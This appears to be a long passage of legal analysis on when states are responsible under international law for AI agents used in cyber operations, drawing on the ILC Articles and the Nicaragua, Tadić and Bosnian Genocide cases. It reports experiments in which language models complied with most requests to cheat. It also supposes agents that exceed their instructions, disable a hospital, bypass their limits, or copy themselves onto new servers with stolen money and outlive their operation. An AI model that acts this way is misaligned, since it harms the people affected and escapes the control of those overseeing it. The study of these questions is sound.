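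Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die task, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, became mostly honest under every warning. The other three mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the participant's message. Warnings worked somewhat better in the tax task, where even the milder ones made most models, but not Llama, honest if they came at the end of the message.

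A ban on cheating that the principal has to type is little help against a principal who wants the AI to cheat, because that principal won't type it. A general warning in the system prompt could cover all of a developer's users, but it was much less effective. Developers can also train a model to refuse dishonest requests, which would not depend on the principal's cooperation, but the experiments tested only warnings in prompts.

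All four models came out in 2023 or 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to the AI agents that firms use at the end of 2026. Newer models may refuse more often, although the oldest of the four was the easiest to restrain. The first two studies are less dated because they used simple programs and measured only what people asked for.

Köbis and colleagues expect unethical behaviour to increase even if people are no more likely to make unethical requests of machines than of other people, because people will delegate more often and machines will refuse less. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on how people and machines interact, makes a similar prediction on the grounds that developers currently design AI systems to please their users. Both predictions depend on models staying compliant.

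Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that delegating to machines made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to pool money to avoid a shared loss, so delegation does not always make people behave worse.

### What a vague goal proves

Investigators who find no explicit order to do harm have only weak evidence that the principal is innocent, because a wrongdoer can give a vague goal instead. About 85 percent of the participants who had a dial set it to something other than full accuracy, and none of them had to tell the machine to misreport a particular roll. Vague goals aren't evidence of guilt either, since honest principals give them all the time.

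In the rival example, the firm told its sales agent to win back customers. That goal is vaguer than the dial, which explicitly set accuracy against profit. Participants who turned the dial towards profit could see that they were giving up accuracy, whereas a manager who types "win back customers" may never have thought about lying. The experiments show how a manager who wanted a smear campaign could get one with this instruction, but they don't measure how many managers who write such instructions want one.

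The firm also asked for no reports, which resembles not clicking the button in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment. The software's default setting would help show whether this was deliberate. A manager who switched off weekly summaries chose not to know, but one who would have had to request them may simply not have thought of asking. The distinction also matters in law, where deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness.

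It would also help to know whether anyone at the firm considered forbidding false claims. A one-line ban was the most effective warning in the experiments and takes almost no effort to write. If the software's seller had recommended such a ban and the manager deleted it, the deletion would be much better evidence of intent than the goal itself.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny, whereas a firm could gain or lose millions from a smear campaign. Participants in the die and tax tasks also faced no threat of investigation. The prospect of a lawsuit might make a firm's managers more careful, or it might make them delegate more, as the threat of punishment did in Zurich. That threat made fair outcomes about as common with delegation (61 percent) as without it (63 percent), but partly because the human delegates feared punishment too.

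The experiments also studied individuals, but in a firm several people usually share a decision. One manager may set the sales target, another may write the agent's instructions, and a third may decide who reads the reports. None of them may intend the harm, or each may be able to say that another was supposed to prevent it. But a shared decision tends to produce emails and witnesses, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

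## When an AI agent's acts are the state's own acts

When the people who set an AI agent running belong to the state, their official acts are the state's acts, whatever anyone ordered, expected or preferred not to hear about. This is the simplest route to state responsibility, under Articles 4, 5 and 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility. It helps victims because they don't have to prove what the state wanted, which is hard to do when the agent was given only a vague goal.

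### Organs, empowered bodies and disobedient officials

Under the International Law Commission's Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. A minister, a mayor or a police officer can be an organ, and a province counts as much as the central government. After the Second World War, a Franco-Italian commission treated Italy as responsible under its peace treaty for a decree of the region of Sicily.

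Article 4 adds that an organ "includes" anyone who has that status under the state's own law, so there can also be organs that the law doesn't list. According to the commentary on the Articles, a state cannot escape responsibility by dividing itself into separate legal bodies, and the police act for the state even where domestic law treats them as independent of the government.

The person must also act in an official capacity. In 1907 a deputy constable in Texas attacked a Mexican consul twice. A claims commission later treated the first assault as a private matter but held the United States responsible for the second, in which the constable showed his badge and took the consul to jail.

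Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the state's law empowers to exercise some governmental authority. Their acts count as the state's only when they are using that authority in the particular case. The commentary gives the example of private security firms that guard prisons. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells a ticket.

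What counts as governmental authority varies between societies and depends on what the powers are, how the state confers them, what they are for, and how accountable the body is to the government for using them. A victim doesn't have to show that the state controlled the act, because Article 5 also covers bodies that use their own discretion. But the category is narrow, and a law that lets all citizens defend themselves doesn't make them officials.

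Under Article 7, if an organ or an Article 5 body acts in its official capacity, its conduct is the state's even when it exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions. In 1929 a commission held Mexico responsible for officers who had killed a French citizen after he refused their demand for money. Although the killing was outside their duties, they had acted as officers and used means that their position gave them. Without this rule, a state could protect itself by writing strict orders and never enforcing them.

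Article 8, not Article 7, covers outsiders who work on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state may therefore avoid responsibility when a contractor disobeys it, but not when a soldier does, which gives states a legal reason to prefer contractors.

### Complete dependence

A state could try to avoid Article 4 by keeping a unit off its books. The International Court of Justice has a test for treating such a group as a state organ anyway, though it is rarely met. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the Court considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had armed and paid to fight Nicaragua's government. It asked whether they depended on the United States so heavily, and were so much under its control, that the law should treat them as an American organ. The Court found that American help had been crucial to the contras, but that the evidence did not show complete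 dependence.

The Court returned to the test in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It said that a group without official status can count as a state organ if it acts in complete dependence on the state and is ultimately "merely the instrument" of it, but that such cases would be exceptional. The Bosnian Serb forces failed the test, partly because their leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which showed a limited but real margin of independence. If a group passes, the state is responsible for everything the group does in that role, and nobody has to prove that the state controlled each operation.

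An AI agent should not count as an unofficial state organ merely because it has no money or territory of its own and whoever runs it can usually switch it off. By that reasoning, every program on a government computer and every rifle in the army's stores would count too. Counting them would add nothing, because Article 4 already covers the officials who use them.

When an outsider runs the agent, it is unclear whether the agent's or the outsider's dependence on the state matters. The agent in the hospital example depends on the contractor for its goal, on the model provider for its model and on a company in state T for its servers. S supplies only money, which goes to the contractor. If an agent departed from its goal, S might also cite this as a margin of independence. The comparison with the Bosnian Serb leaders would be poor, because they could disagree with Belgrade and act on the disagreement,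 while an agent that misreads an instruction has made an error. A state also should not gain a defence because it tested its software badly.

The test makes more sense if V applies it to the contractor. If S's intelligence service had founded the company, paid all its staff and chosen every job, the company would look like part of the service. It would not look that way if it had other clients, its own savings and the ability to refuse work. The evidence can be mixed, as with Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company that also had ordinary customers.

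### The argument that autonomy breaks attribution

Some lawyers think that AI could create a difficulty even when the state's own officials run the system. The argument goes like this:

1. The rules attribute to states the conduct of persons, acting alone or in groups.
2. A sufficiently autonomous AI agent acts without any person's decision.
3. So the agent's act is nobody's conduct, and the rules cannot attribute it to a state.

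The text of the Articles supports the first premise well. Bérénice Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022), finds that the Articles and their commentary refer throughout to human beings, individuals and groups of persons. Even an "entity" consists of humans. Boutin concludes that human conduct is a precondition for state responsibility.

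The second premise is plausible for at least some systems. Boutin describes software that works too fast and on too much data for its operator to follow. The operator may be able to approve or stop an attack but have no real means of judging which to do, and people in that position tend to accept what the system recommends. The result is hard to call the operator's decision.

According to Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the international lawyer Jaemin Lee thinks AI systems may eventually exceed human control to such an extent that the law would have to treat them as legal persons. Holding a creator or owner responsible for acts it neither knew about nor controlled would then be problematic. Lee therefore considers the question of responsibility unsettled until lawyers decide what kind of thing an AI system is.

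Lee's worry about knowledge and control fits a case against an individual programmer better than one against a state. A government has never been able to escape responsibility for what an army patrol did by showing that the cabinet did not know about it. The conclusion would also reward states for removing people from decisions, since a state would be responsible for less as its agents became more autonomous. Neither point refutes the argument, however, because the rules could have a gap.

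### The decision to deploy

The usual reply is that no person chose the agent's particular act, but attribution doesn't require anyone to have chosen it. On this view, the agent is an instrument, and the law attributes to the state the official's decision to use it. Similarly, laying a mine is the army's act even though the soldier who lays it doesn't decide who will step on it.

Malware is a closer comparison for AI agents. NotPetya, a destructive program that US prosecutors traced to Russian military intelligence officers, spread by itself beyond Ukraine in 2017. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Nobody chose each of those victims. If attribution required a human decision for every victim, much of that damage could not be attributed to anyone.

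Boutin identifies where the human decision lies in different kinds of system. If a soldier uses software as a visual aid and can also see the target, the soldier's own acts are enough. If an air defence system fires automatically once activated, the decision lies with the people who activated it and set its limits. Many systems fall between these, with an operator who formally approves each recommendation but may have little real say. For these, Boutin would rely on either the operator's conduct or the earlier decision to adopt the system, depending on how much control the operator had.

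The remaining case is a future system so independent that its link to any human act is too weak to support attribution. Gupta reads Boutin as absolving the state here, but Boutin's article is more cautious. Boutin suggests that the law could treat the machine itself as an agent acting under the state's instructions or control, but dislikes this solution because it implies that machines can have legal personality, and would rather keep the decisions with humans. Boutin concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states.

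Gupta also thinks that existing law can deal with present systems but objects to Boutin's reasoning, which ties attribution to a causal link between human conduct and the breach. Gupta considers causation irrelevant to attribution. The Commission's commentary partly supports this objection, since it bases attribution on legal criteria and not simply on factual causation. But if the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the agent, V must still connect that decision to the dead screens in its hospitals to show a breach. Causation seems to belong at that stage, and it will often be easy to establish, because the agent would not have been in the network if nobody had launched it.

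Lee has also proposed, more directly, that an AI system could itself be an "organ" or "entity" if a state delegates authority to it. Gupta rejects this as a reading of the present rules, which were written throughout with people in mind, and notes that another supporter, Magdalena Pacholska, accepts that it is a proposal for changing the law. States that deploy AI agents through their own officials don't need this solution, because those officials are already organs.

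Malik and colleagues argue that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, Article 4 applies, and it makes no difference to attribution who or what carried out the final step. Writers on autonomous weapons often turn to Article 8, but its demanding test of control over a particular operation is for people outside the state. Asking whether the command had "effective control" of its own software would give the state a defence it shouldn't have.

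### When the agent departs from its orders

Lawyers who think a state is responsible for an agent that departs from its instructions often cite Article 7. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state which deploys an AI-enabled cyber capability becomes responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that Article 7 prevents it from using disobedience as a defence. Gupta replies that Article 7 applies to the human commander who exceeds orders and does not cover the AI system.

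Gupta is right about the wording, but this does little to help the state. If an officer launches an agent against a target that headquarters had forbidden, Article 7 applies to the officer directly. If the officer obeys every order but the agent departs from its instructions, no organ has disobeyed anyone, and the launch is an official act under Article 4. Article 7 is still a useful comparison, because it makes the state responsible even for a soldier who understands an order and chooses to defy it. It would be strange to excuse the state when its software, which is less able to defy anyone, does something the officer did not want.

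Article 4 doesn't require foreseeability, so a surprising result doesn't stop launching an AI agent from being the state's act. Foreseeability is a sensible test for whether a state used force unlawfully or failed to take enough care. Marques gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that was designed to attack particular industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. Marques counts this as foreseeable because such spreading is a known risk of this kind of tool. Marques also counts well-documented ways of manipulating an AI system, such as corrupting its data, as foreseeable, so only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain.

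A state that was surprised by what its agent did could plead *force majeure* under Article 23. It would have to show that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control had made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. The plea fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation, or if the state had assumed the risk. A state whose intelligence service sent an agent into foreign networks with a one-sentence goal would struggle to argue that it had done neither.

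The instrument view is harder to defend when an agent outlives the operation. Suppose an agent copies itself to new servers, pays for them with stolen money, and disables a hospital two years after the service has closed the project. The launch was still an official act, but calling the damage the service's own act becomes less convincing as more time passes and other people alter the agent. A stronger claim might then be that the service failed to shut the agent down or warn anyone.

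### What states have said about autonomous weapons

Governments have mostly rejected the idea that responsibility can pass to a machine. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main treaty forum for the issue, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, including that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". In 2022, Gupta notes, the treaty's group of government experts stressed that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts, including those that involve autonomous weapons. The humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) cites the group's 2017 report for the same principle as it applies to AI.

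The 2022 statement restates Article 1 of the Articles on State Responsibility for a new kind of weapon. Everyone in the dispute about autonomy can accept that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts. They disagree about whether an autonomous system's act is the state's in the first place, which the statement doesn't settle. The principle about machines comes closer to an answer, as does the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI outside the Geneva talks, which affirmed that humans remain responsible for the use and effects of military AI. But neither is binding, and neither specifies which human's conduct makes an act the state's.

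States have also disagreed about whether to negotiate a treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for new law on autonomous weapons, 42 states said in a joint statement in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, the "rolling text". Later that year 156 states voted for a UN resolution that urged the parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". But the expert group works by consensus, so a few opponents can delay the rest.

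The group's mandate ran until 2026, when the treaty's parties were due to hold a review conference. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists it for 16 to 20 November in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) urged states to use the conference to mandate negotiations on a legal instrument.

Existing rules already attribute an army's use of an AI system to its state, but a treaty could add rules that are missing. For example, Boutin suggests that states discuss strict liability for military AI, under which a state would be liable for some harm even if it had taken care.

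### If the intelligence service runs the agent itself

In the hospital example, the contractor is not an organ of S. It probably does not exercise governmental authority under S's law either, and nothing suggests that it depends completely on S. V therefore gets little help from Articles 4 and 5 and has to rely on Article 8 or on something S failed to do.

If S's intelligence service instead runs the agent itself, with the same rented model, the same servers in T and the same one-sentence goal, the operation is S's act, because the service is an organ of the state and its officers launched the agent as part of their work. V doesn't need to show that anyone mentioned hospitals or controlled the agent's steps. The operation is still S's act even if S proves that the officer in charge ignored service rules protecting hospitals.

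If an officer used the agent to settle a private quarrel, S's responsibility would depend on whether the officer acted in an official capacity. The Mexican case of 1929 suggests that using the service's accounts and tools would support holding S responsible, but the Texas constable's first assault shows that an official can still act privately.

S can still deny that its service ran the agent, and V has to prove that it did. As Malik and colleagues point out, the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, says that showing an operation came from government computers is usually not enough evidence alone. Removing the contractor therefore improves V's legal position, but it does not necessarily give V more evidence and leaves one fewer possible witness.

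V must also identify an obligation that S breached. State responsibility does not generally require fault, but some obligations include a mental element. Boutin's example is genocide, which requires an intention to destroy a protected group. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs is less clear. It requires coercion, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can coerce by accident. If S and V were at war, S might argue that it had not made a hospital the "object" of an attack that its agent chose. In all these cases, S would accept that the act was its own but argue about what its officers had in mind.

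Other obligations depend more on effects. Marques finds that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States mainly look at a cyber operation's consequences when judging whether it was a use of force, and that states' statements on this question rarely require proof that the harm was intended. A long outage that killed patients would be much easier to call a use of force than one that disabled screens for a few hours.

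S may have breached an obligation before the agent entered V's network. Parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Boutin argues that this duty extends to military AI systems that are not weapons, and that a state buying such a system must seek information about it from the supplier. "Wilful blindness" is no excuse, so choosing not to know how an agent behaves could itself be part of a state's breach. However, Malik and colleagues report that no state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

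Attributing the attack to S doesn't show what the individual officers knew or intended, which a court would need to establish if it tried them for a crime.

### American companies that hack for the government

A new American programme falls between using a state organ and hiring an outsider. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, directs the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to let vetted American companies spy on foreign cybercrime groups and disrupt their systems. Each company signs a contract with one of the departments, which may require a bond of at least $1 million. Two federal directors must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force.

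The memorandum does not mention AI agents. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not exclude them, and expects the administration to be open to their use.

Much of the evidence suggests that Article 5 applies to these private companies. Ordinary businesses have no right to break into foreign computers to fight crime, and these companies would do so for a public purpose and report to the government. But Article 5 requires the state's law to empower them. The memorandum and the contracts are not a statute, and they describe companies working under federal direction rather than holding powers of their own, which sounds more like Article 8.

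The answer depends partly on an unsettled point of American law. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) explains that the programme appears to rely on an exemption in the main federal anti-hacking statute for lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. No court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects private companies that do such work for the government. If it does protect them, the case for applying Article 5 is fairly strong.

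Whether the company falls under Article 5 or Article 8 makes little difference when an operation stays within what the federal directors approved. The directors are organs of the state, their written approval is an official act, and the company is carrying out their instructions. The choice of article matters when the company's AI agent exceeds that approval. If the company is an Article 5 body, Article 7 makes the United States responsible for the excess as well. If only Article 8 applies, the United States could more easily argue that the excess was not its act.

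Cooper and Chertoff warn companies that an agent which bypasses its limits would "by definition" operate outside government supervision, which could expose the company to significant liability under American law. Between states, Article 7 could still make the United States responsible for the same conduct, even if the company loses its protection at home. The memorandum requires procedures under which a company that discovers it has exceeded an approved operation must stop and notify the government. This may limit the damage, but it would not change whether the excess is attributed to the United States.

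The companies may also continue other lawful defensive work. If one of their agents damaged a foreign server while guarding a bank's network, the company would not be using governmental authority, so Article 5 would not apply. An investigator who found the same agent in two foreign networks might therefore need the company's contracts and approvals to tell which intrusion was the government's.

The programme differs from most uses of proxies because the United States has announced it and insists on being in control. That insistence helps protect the companies from prosecution at home, but it would also be useful evidence for a foreign government seeking to hold the United States responsible.

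Deniability matters more for the programme's targets, which must be foreign groups that are neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. Under the memorandum, officials must assume that a group meets this description unless "clear intelligence" establishes otherwise. A gang that takes half its jobs from an intelligence service could therefore be a permitted target. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption probably reflects the use of proxies whose links to foreign governments are hard to prove, and may signal that disrupting them is a priority.

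The presumption turns a successful denial into a disadvantage, because a government that has insisted its hackers are ordinary criminals cannot easily protest that the United States has attacked its operatives. But the presumption is an instruction to American officials and does not decide a group's status in international law. If the supposed gang turned out to be a unit of S's intelligence service, the United States would have broken into the systems of a state organ. And S may be responsible for what a gang does even if American officials assume the gang is private.

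## Instructions, direction and effective control

States are not normally responsible for what private people do. The main exception is Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which treats the conduct of "a person or group of persons" as the state's act if they were in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they did it. V needs this exception to treat the contractor's attack as S's own.

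The article does not define instructions, direction or control. Courts have said most about control, in cases about armed groups with foreign backers.

### Nicaragua and the contras

Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contra rebels. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" the FDN, one of the two main contra forces. According to press reports, the contras grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983 as American money arrived. American agencies also gave them supply aircraft and information on troop movements, and helped plan some of their operations. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, said that the CIA chose or approved the movement's leaders. He also said that it told the fighters to spare farms and crops in 1983 and to do the opposite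 in 1984.

Nicaragua accused the contras of killing, kidnapping and torturing civilians, and argued that these were American acts because the contras had no real autonomy. The judges held that even a decisive American role in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their whole operation would not make the abuses American acts, because the contras could still have committed them without American control. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

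Nicaragua also pointed out that each contra offensive followed a new round of American funding. The judges accepted that the contras could not launch an offensive until the money arrived, but did not accept that the United States had planned a particular offensive each time it paid. V faces the same difficulty, because a payment to the contractor does not show what S was paying for.

The Court did hold the United States responsible for the acts of a smaller group, whom the CIA apparently called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". These men mined Nicaragua's ports and attacked its oil facilities. The CIA paid and instructed them, American agents helped plan and direct the attacks, and the United States supplied the speedboats and guns. Nobody proved that American military personnel took part directly, but the Court did not require that. The operation also had a cover story. President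 Reagan said in a television interview that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines, and Chamorro stated that the CIA had told the FDN to claim responsibility for some of the other attacks.

### Tadić and overall control

A looser test comes from *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), an appeal judgment of the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was tried for crimes during the war in Bosnia, and some of the charges applied only if the war was international. That depended on whether Yugoslavia had controlled the Bosnian Serb forces fighting the Bosnian government.

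The judges saw no reason for international law to require a high degree of control in every case. For an organised armed group, "overall control" was enough. The state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, as well as finance and equip it, but did not have to control each operation. An organised group has a chain of command and rules that its members normally follow, so a state that helps run the group can expect to influence what they all do. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges kept a stricter test.

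### Why the Court kept effective control

Bosnia relied on overall control when it asked the International Court of Justice to hold Serbia responsible for genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. In its 2007 judgment the Court applied effective control instead, and found that Bosnia had not met it. The judges had three objections to the looser test:

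- The Yugoslavia tribunal tried individuals, so it did not need to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group.
- Overall control may be a good way to decide whether a war is international, but it does not follow that the same test should decide whether a state is responsible for a particular crime in that war.
- A state is responsible only for its own conduct, which includes the conduct of people acting on its behalf. Overall control would make it responsible for acts that are too remote from anything its organs did.

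The judges also held that the state must have given instructions or exercised control for each operation in which the violations occurred, not just for the group's activities in general. Bosnia argued that genocide needs a different standard because it consists of many acts spread over time and place. The Court replied that the rules of attribution are the same for every kind of wrong unless states have clearly adopted a special rule.

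One of the five Tadić judges objected. *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (Cassese, 2007) calls effective control a very exacting test that raises serious problems of evidence. Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* sides with the Court. On this view, the two tests are not really rivals, because the tribunal could classify the war in Bosnia under the law of armed conflict without revising the law of state responsibility.

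| | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Main cases | Nicaragua (1986), Bosnian Genocide (2007) | Tadić (1999) |
| What the judges had to decide | Whether a state was responsible for a group's abuses | Whether a war was international |
| Actors it was made for | Any person or group outside the state | Organised armed groups with a chain of command |
| What the state must have done | Controlled the particular operation | Supported the group and helped to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity |
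| What counts as the state's act | Acts in the course of that operation | The group's acts generally |

Chen and colleagues report that most courts and scholars use effective control to decide whether a state is responsible, and cite the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland as taking this position on cyber operations. Chatham House reports that overall control is generally considered sufficient under the law of armed conflict. This is hard to reconcile with the 2007 judgment, which also concerned wartime crimes, unless Chatham House is referring only to deciding what kind of war is under way. V should therefore not count on the looser overall control test, even if it is at war with S.

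### Three separate grounds

Many lawyers treat "direction or control" in Article 8 as a single standard, while Cassese grouped direction with instructions. Mačák argues, partly from the International Law Commission's drafting history, that instructions, direction and control are three separate grounds. A 1974 draft covered people "acting on behalf of" the state. In 1998 James Crawford, who was leading the work, proposed "on the instructions of, or under the direction and control of" the state. The drafting committee then changed "direction and control" to "direction or control" because it did not want to require both. In its commentary, the Commission supports Mačák's reading by stating that any one of the three is enough, although it discusses direction and control together.

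Instructions are the simplest ground. The state decides on an act and tells an outsider to do it, and the outsider accepts. For example, a state might tell a university's IT department to flood a particular website with traffic. A public appeal to patriotic hackers does not count, because the state has no authority over whoever responds. A shared aim is not enough either. The instructions can be broad, but they must show that the state wanted to authorise the unlawful conduct. Mačák warns that a state that keeps them vague on purpose risks the recipient interpreting them in a way that makes the state responsible.

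Direction involves a continuing relationship in which the state guides an outsider without expressly ordering each act. Mačák takes one sign of it, "some form of threat or inducement", from a trade dispute before the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. The example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. People outside government reportedly wrote parts of it, probably without knowing what the whole was for. If so, they received more continuous guidance than a simple instruction, but had too much freedom to be under effective control. Courts have said so little about direction that V could not rely on it with much confidence.

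Effective control requires the state to control how an operation starts, how outsiders carry it out and how it ends. Chen and colleagues repeat an example in which a state secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a widely used program. The state oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches its intended targets.

Whether attribution rests on instructions or on effective control matters most when an outsider disobeys. If a state hires a company to test the security of the state's own networks and the company uses its access to attack another country, the company has clearly gone beyond its instructions, and the attack is not the state's act. But if a state has effective control of an operation, the commentary treats outsiders' actions in it as the state's even when they ignore a particular instruction.

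### Whose control matters

When a contractor uses an AI agent, there are two relationships to examine: S's influence over the contractor and the contractor's influence over the agent. Article 8 concerns persons, and the person outside the state here is the contractor, so V has to show that S instructed, directed or controlled the contractor. If the agent is the contractor's instrument, launching it is the contractor's conduct, however little the contractor supervised it afterwards.

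If the model provider's logs contain the one-sentence goal, V's investigators have the contractor's instruction to the software, not S's instruction to the contractor. The goal may be much broader than anything S requested, or it may be narrower. V needs the earlier conversation between S and the contractor, and no AI company has a log of it.

S might argue in its defence that the contractor had little control over the agent. The commentary excludes conduct that was only incidentally connected with an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". If the agent had begun mining cryptocurrency on the hospital's servers, S could reasonably say that this had nothing to do with the operation. The defence is less persuasive for an agent that disabled the hospital network in pursuit of the goal, because that attack was part of the operation, even if nobody expected it.

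S could also control the software without controlling the contractor. If S's officers used their own login to operate the agent themselves, their acts would be S's under Article 4. S would then lose the legal advantage of having hired a contractor.

### Goals and operations

The Court's requirement of control over each operation depends on people being able to tell one operation from the next. This is usually possible with rebels, whose commanders plan one raid at a time. But an AI agent with a broad goal might enter forty networks in a week without anyone planning any of the intrusions separately.

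V could describe the agent's whole run, from launch to shutdown, as one operation. S would answer that each intrusion was a separate operation and that it did not control the one at the hospital. The case law partly supports both. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state must control the operation during which a violation occurs, but need not control every act within it. Under the 2007 judgment, however, control over a group's activities in general is not enough.

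The agent's task might be a sensible basis for deciding what counts as a single operation. If the task is to disable one agency's computers for a few days, the agent's run looks like a single operation even if it takes thousands of steps. If the agent keeps finding new victims for months, its run looks more like the contras' entire war. No international court has ruled on this, and Chatham House finds there have been no international cyber disputes so far.

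A broad goal makes it harder for V to show that S controlled a particular intrusion. But V may find it easier to show that the intrusion was within S's instructions, because a broad instruction covers more acts than a narrow one.

A broad goal is not an instruction for every act done in pursuit of it. Much depends on whether the goal itself calls for unlawful harm. Suppose S asked the contractor to disrupt public services in V. Disabling a hospital fulfils that request, and S left the choice of service to others. Suppose instead that S asked only for documents from V's health ministry. The commentary recommends considering whether an unauthorised act was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". Copying files from a hospital server connected to the ministry might be incidental, but shutting down the hospital's computers would normally go beyond the request. The commentary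 adds that a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully.

S could cite the Tehran embassy case, which Mačák discusses. Before militants seized the American embassy in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini urged young Iranians to "expand with all their might their attacks" against the United States and Israel. The Court found that this general call did not authorise the seizure. But Khomeini was addressing the youth of a whole country and had not hired any of them for a task. The same words would be much better evidence of an instruction if an intelligence officer said them to a contractor and then paid for the result.

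Whether S knew how the contractor worked would also matter. An officer who asks a human team to "cause disruption" might expect it to know roughly which targets are off limits, or to check before attacking a hospital. If the officer knows that the contractor will hand the goal to software that chooses its own targets without checking, it is harder to claim that those limits were implied.

### A power to stop that nobody uses

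In 1983 a congressional committee described the contras as an independent force and concluded that the United States could control them only by ending its aid. The ICJ thought that the contras' dependence on this aid gave the United States the potential to control them, but that what mattered was how far it had used that potential. The contras kept fighting after their American military funding ended in 1984. By analogy, S does not control an operation merely because it could have stopped it.

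Cutting the contras' funding did not stop them, because they had weapons and private donors, but a working kill switch stops an agent at once. An officer who watches an attack and could use the switch has therefore more obviously decided to let it continue than a government that keeps funding rebels. Chen and colleagues' account of effective control includes the power to prevent an operation from succeeding.

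But they list it alongside control over how the operation starts and proceeds, so it is not enough by itself. The model provider can usually stop an agent by closing the account, and so can the company in state T that rents out the servers. If an unused power to stop an agent amounted to control, each of them would control every agent on its systems, including agents it had never heard of.

### Whether the test rewards looking away

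The effective control test seems to give states a reason to supervise their contractors less. Suppose one state vets its contractor's targets, reads the reports and intervenes when something goes wrong, while another pays its contractor and hears nothing more. The first state's contractor is less likely to damage a hospital, but if it does so anyway, that state is much closer to having effective control. Chen and colleagues note that states can deliberately keep their involvement in cyber operations below the threshold and still benefit from those operations.

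The incentive existed in 1986, but an AI agent that works competently with little supervision may make it cheaper to act on.

Mačák argues that the strict test promotes stability. If it were harder for a state to dissociate itself from a cyber operation, its rivals could more easily accuse it without foundation, which might escalate a conflict. This argument is only partly convincing. V would have to prove the facts under either test, but a looser test would let V take countermeasures in response to less serious involvement, which would make mistakes about that involvement more dangerous.

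The Court also objected on principle in 2007 that no state should be responsible for conduct that was not its own. This objection is strong when a state asked for ministry documents and the software disabled a hospital. It is much weaker when the state asked for disruption and let software choose the victims, since the state wanted harm of that kind. But V may not need to prove control in that second case, because the attack could count as carrying out an instruction. If courts read broad instructions realistically, the effective control test will protect fewer of the states that seem to deserve it least, though it will still protect a state that says very little or whose requests nobody can recover.

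The strict test also leaves the state responsible for what its own officials did. The ICJ held in Nicaragua that the United States was responsible for its own conduct, including its dealings with the contras, even though the contras' abuses were not attributable to it. V could therefore complain about S's payment if S made it to support attacks on V. This claim would be different from, and probably smaller than, a claim for the attack itself.

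### Proposals to loosen the test

Some lawyers would use overall control, or a still looser idea of "soft control", for cyber operations. The Nicaragua judgment is older than the World Wide Web, and according to Chatham House, these lawyers reason that the present criteria date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks that mostly only states could supply, whereas hackers can now buy their tools cheaply and need no state's help.

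Supporters of a looser test can find some room for it in the existing rules. The commentary says that whether a state had enough control is "a matter for appreciation in each case", and Article 55 lets states adopt special rules for particular subjects. But in 2016 Mačák found little evidence that states had accepted a looser test for cyber operations. Almost a decade later, Chen and colleagues still thought it was too early to say that the law had changed, though they accepted that a special rule could develop through state practice.

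Such practice accumulates slowly. Many governments have publicly blamed others for cyber operations, but Chatham House finds that none has explicitly linked its accusation to a violation of international law. When governments don't make the legal claim, others have little reason to accept or reject a new legal test. Chatham House expects that agreeing on a change would take years and that states benefiting from the present difficulties would oppose it.

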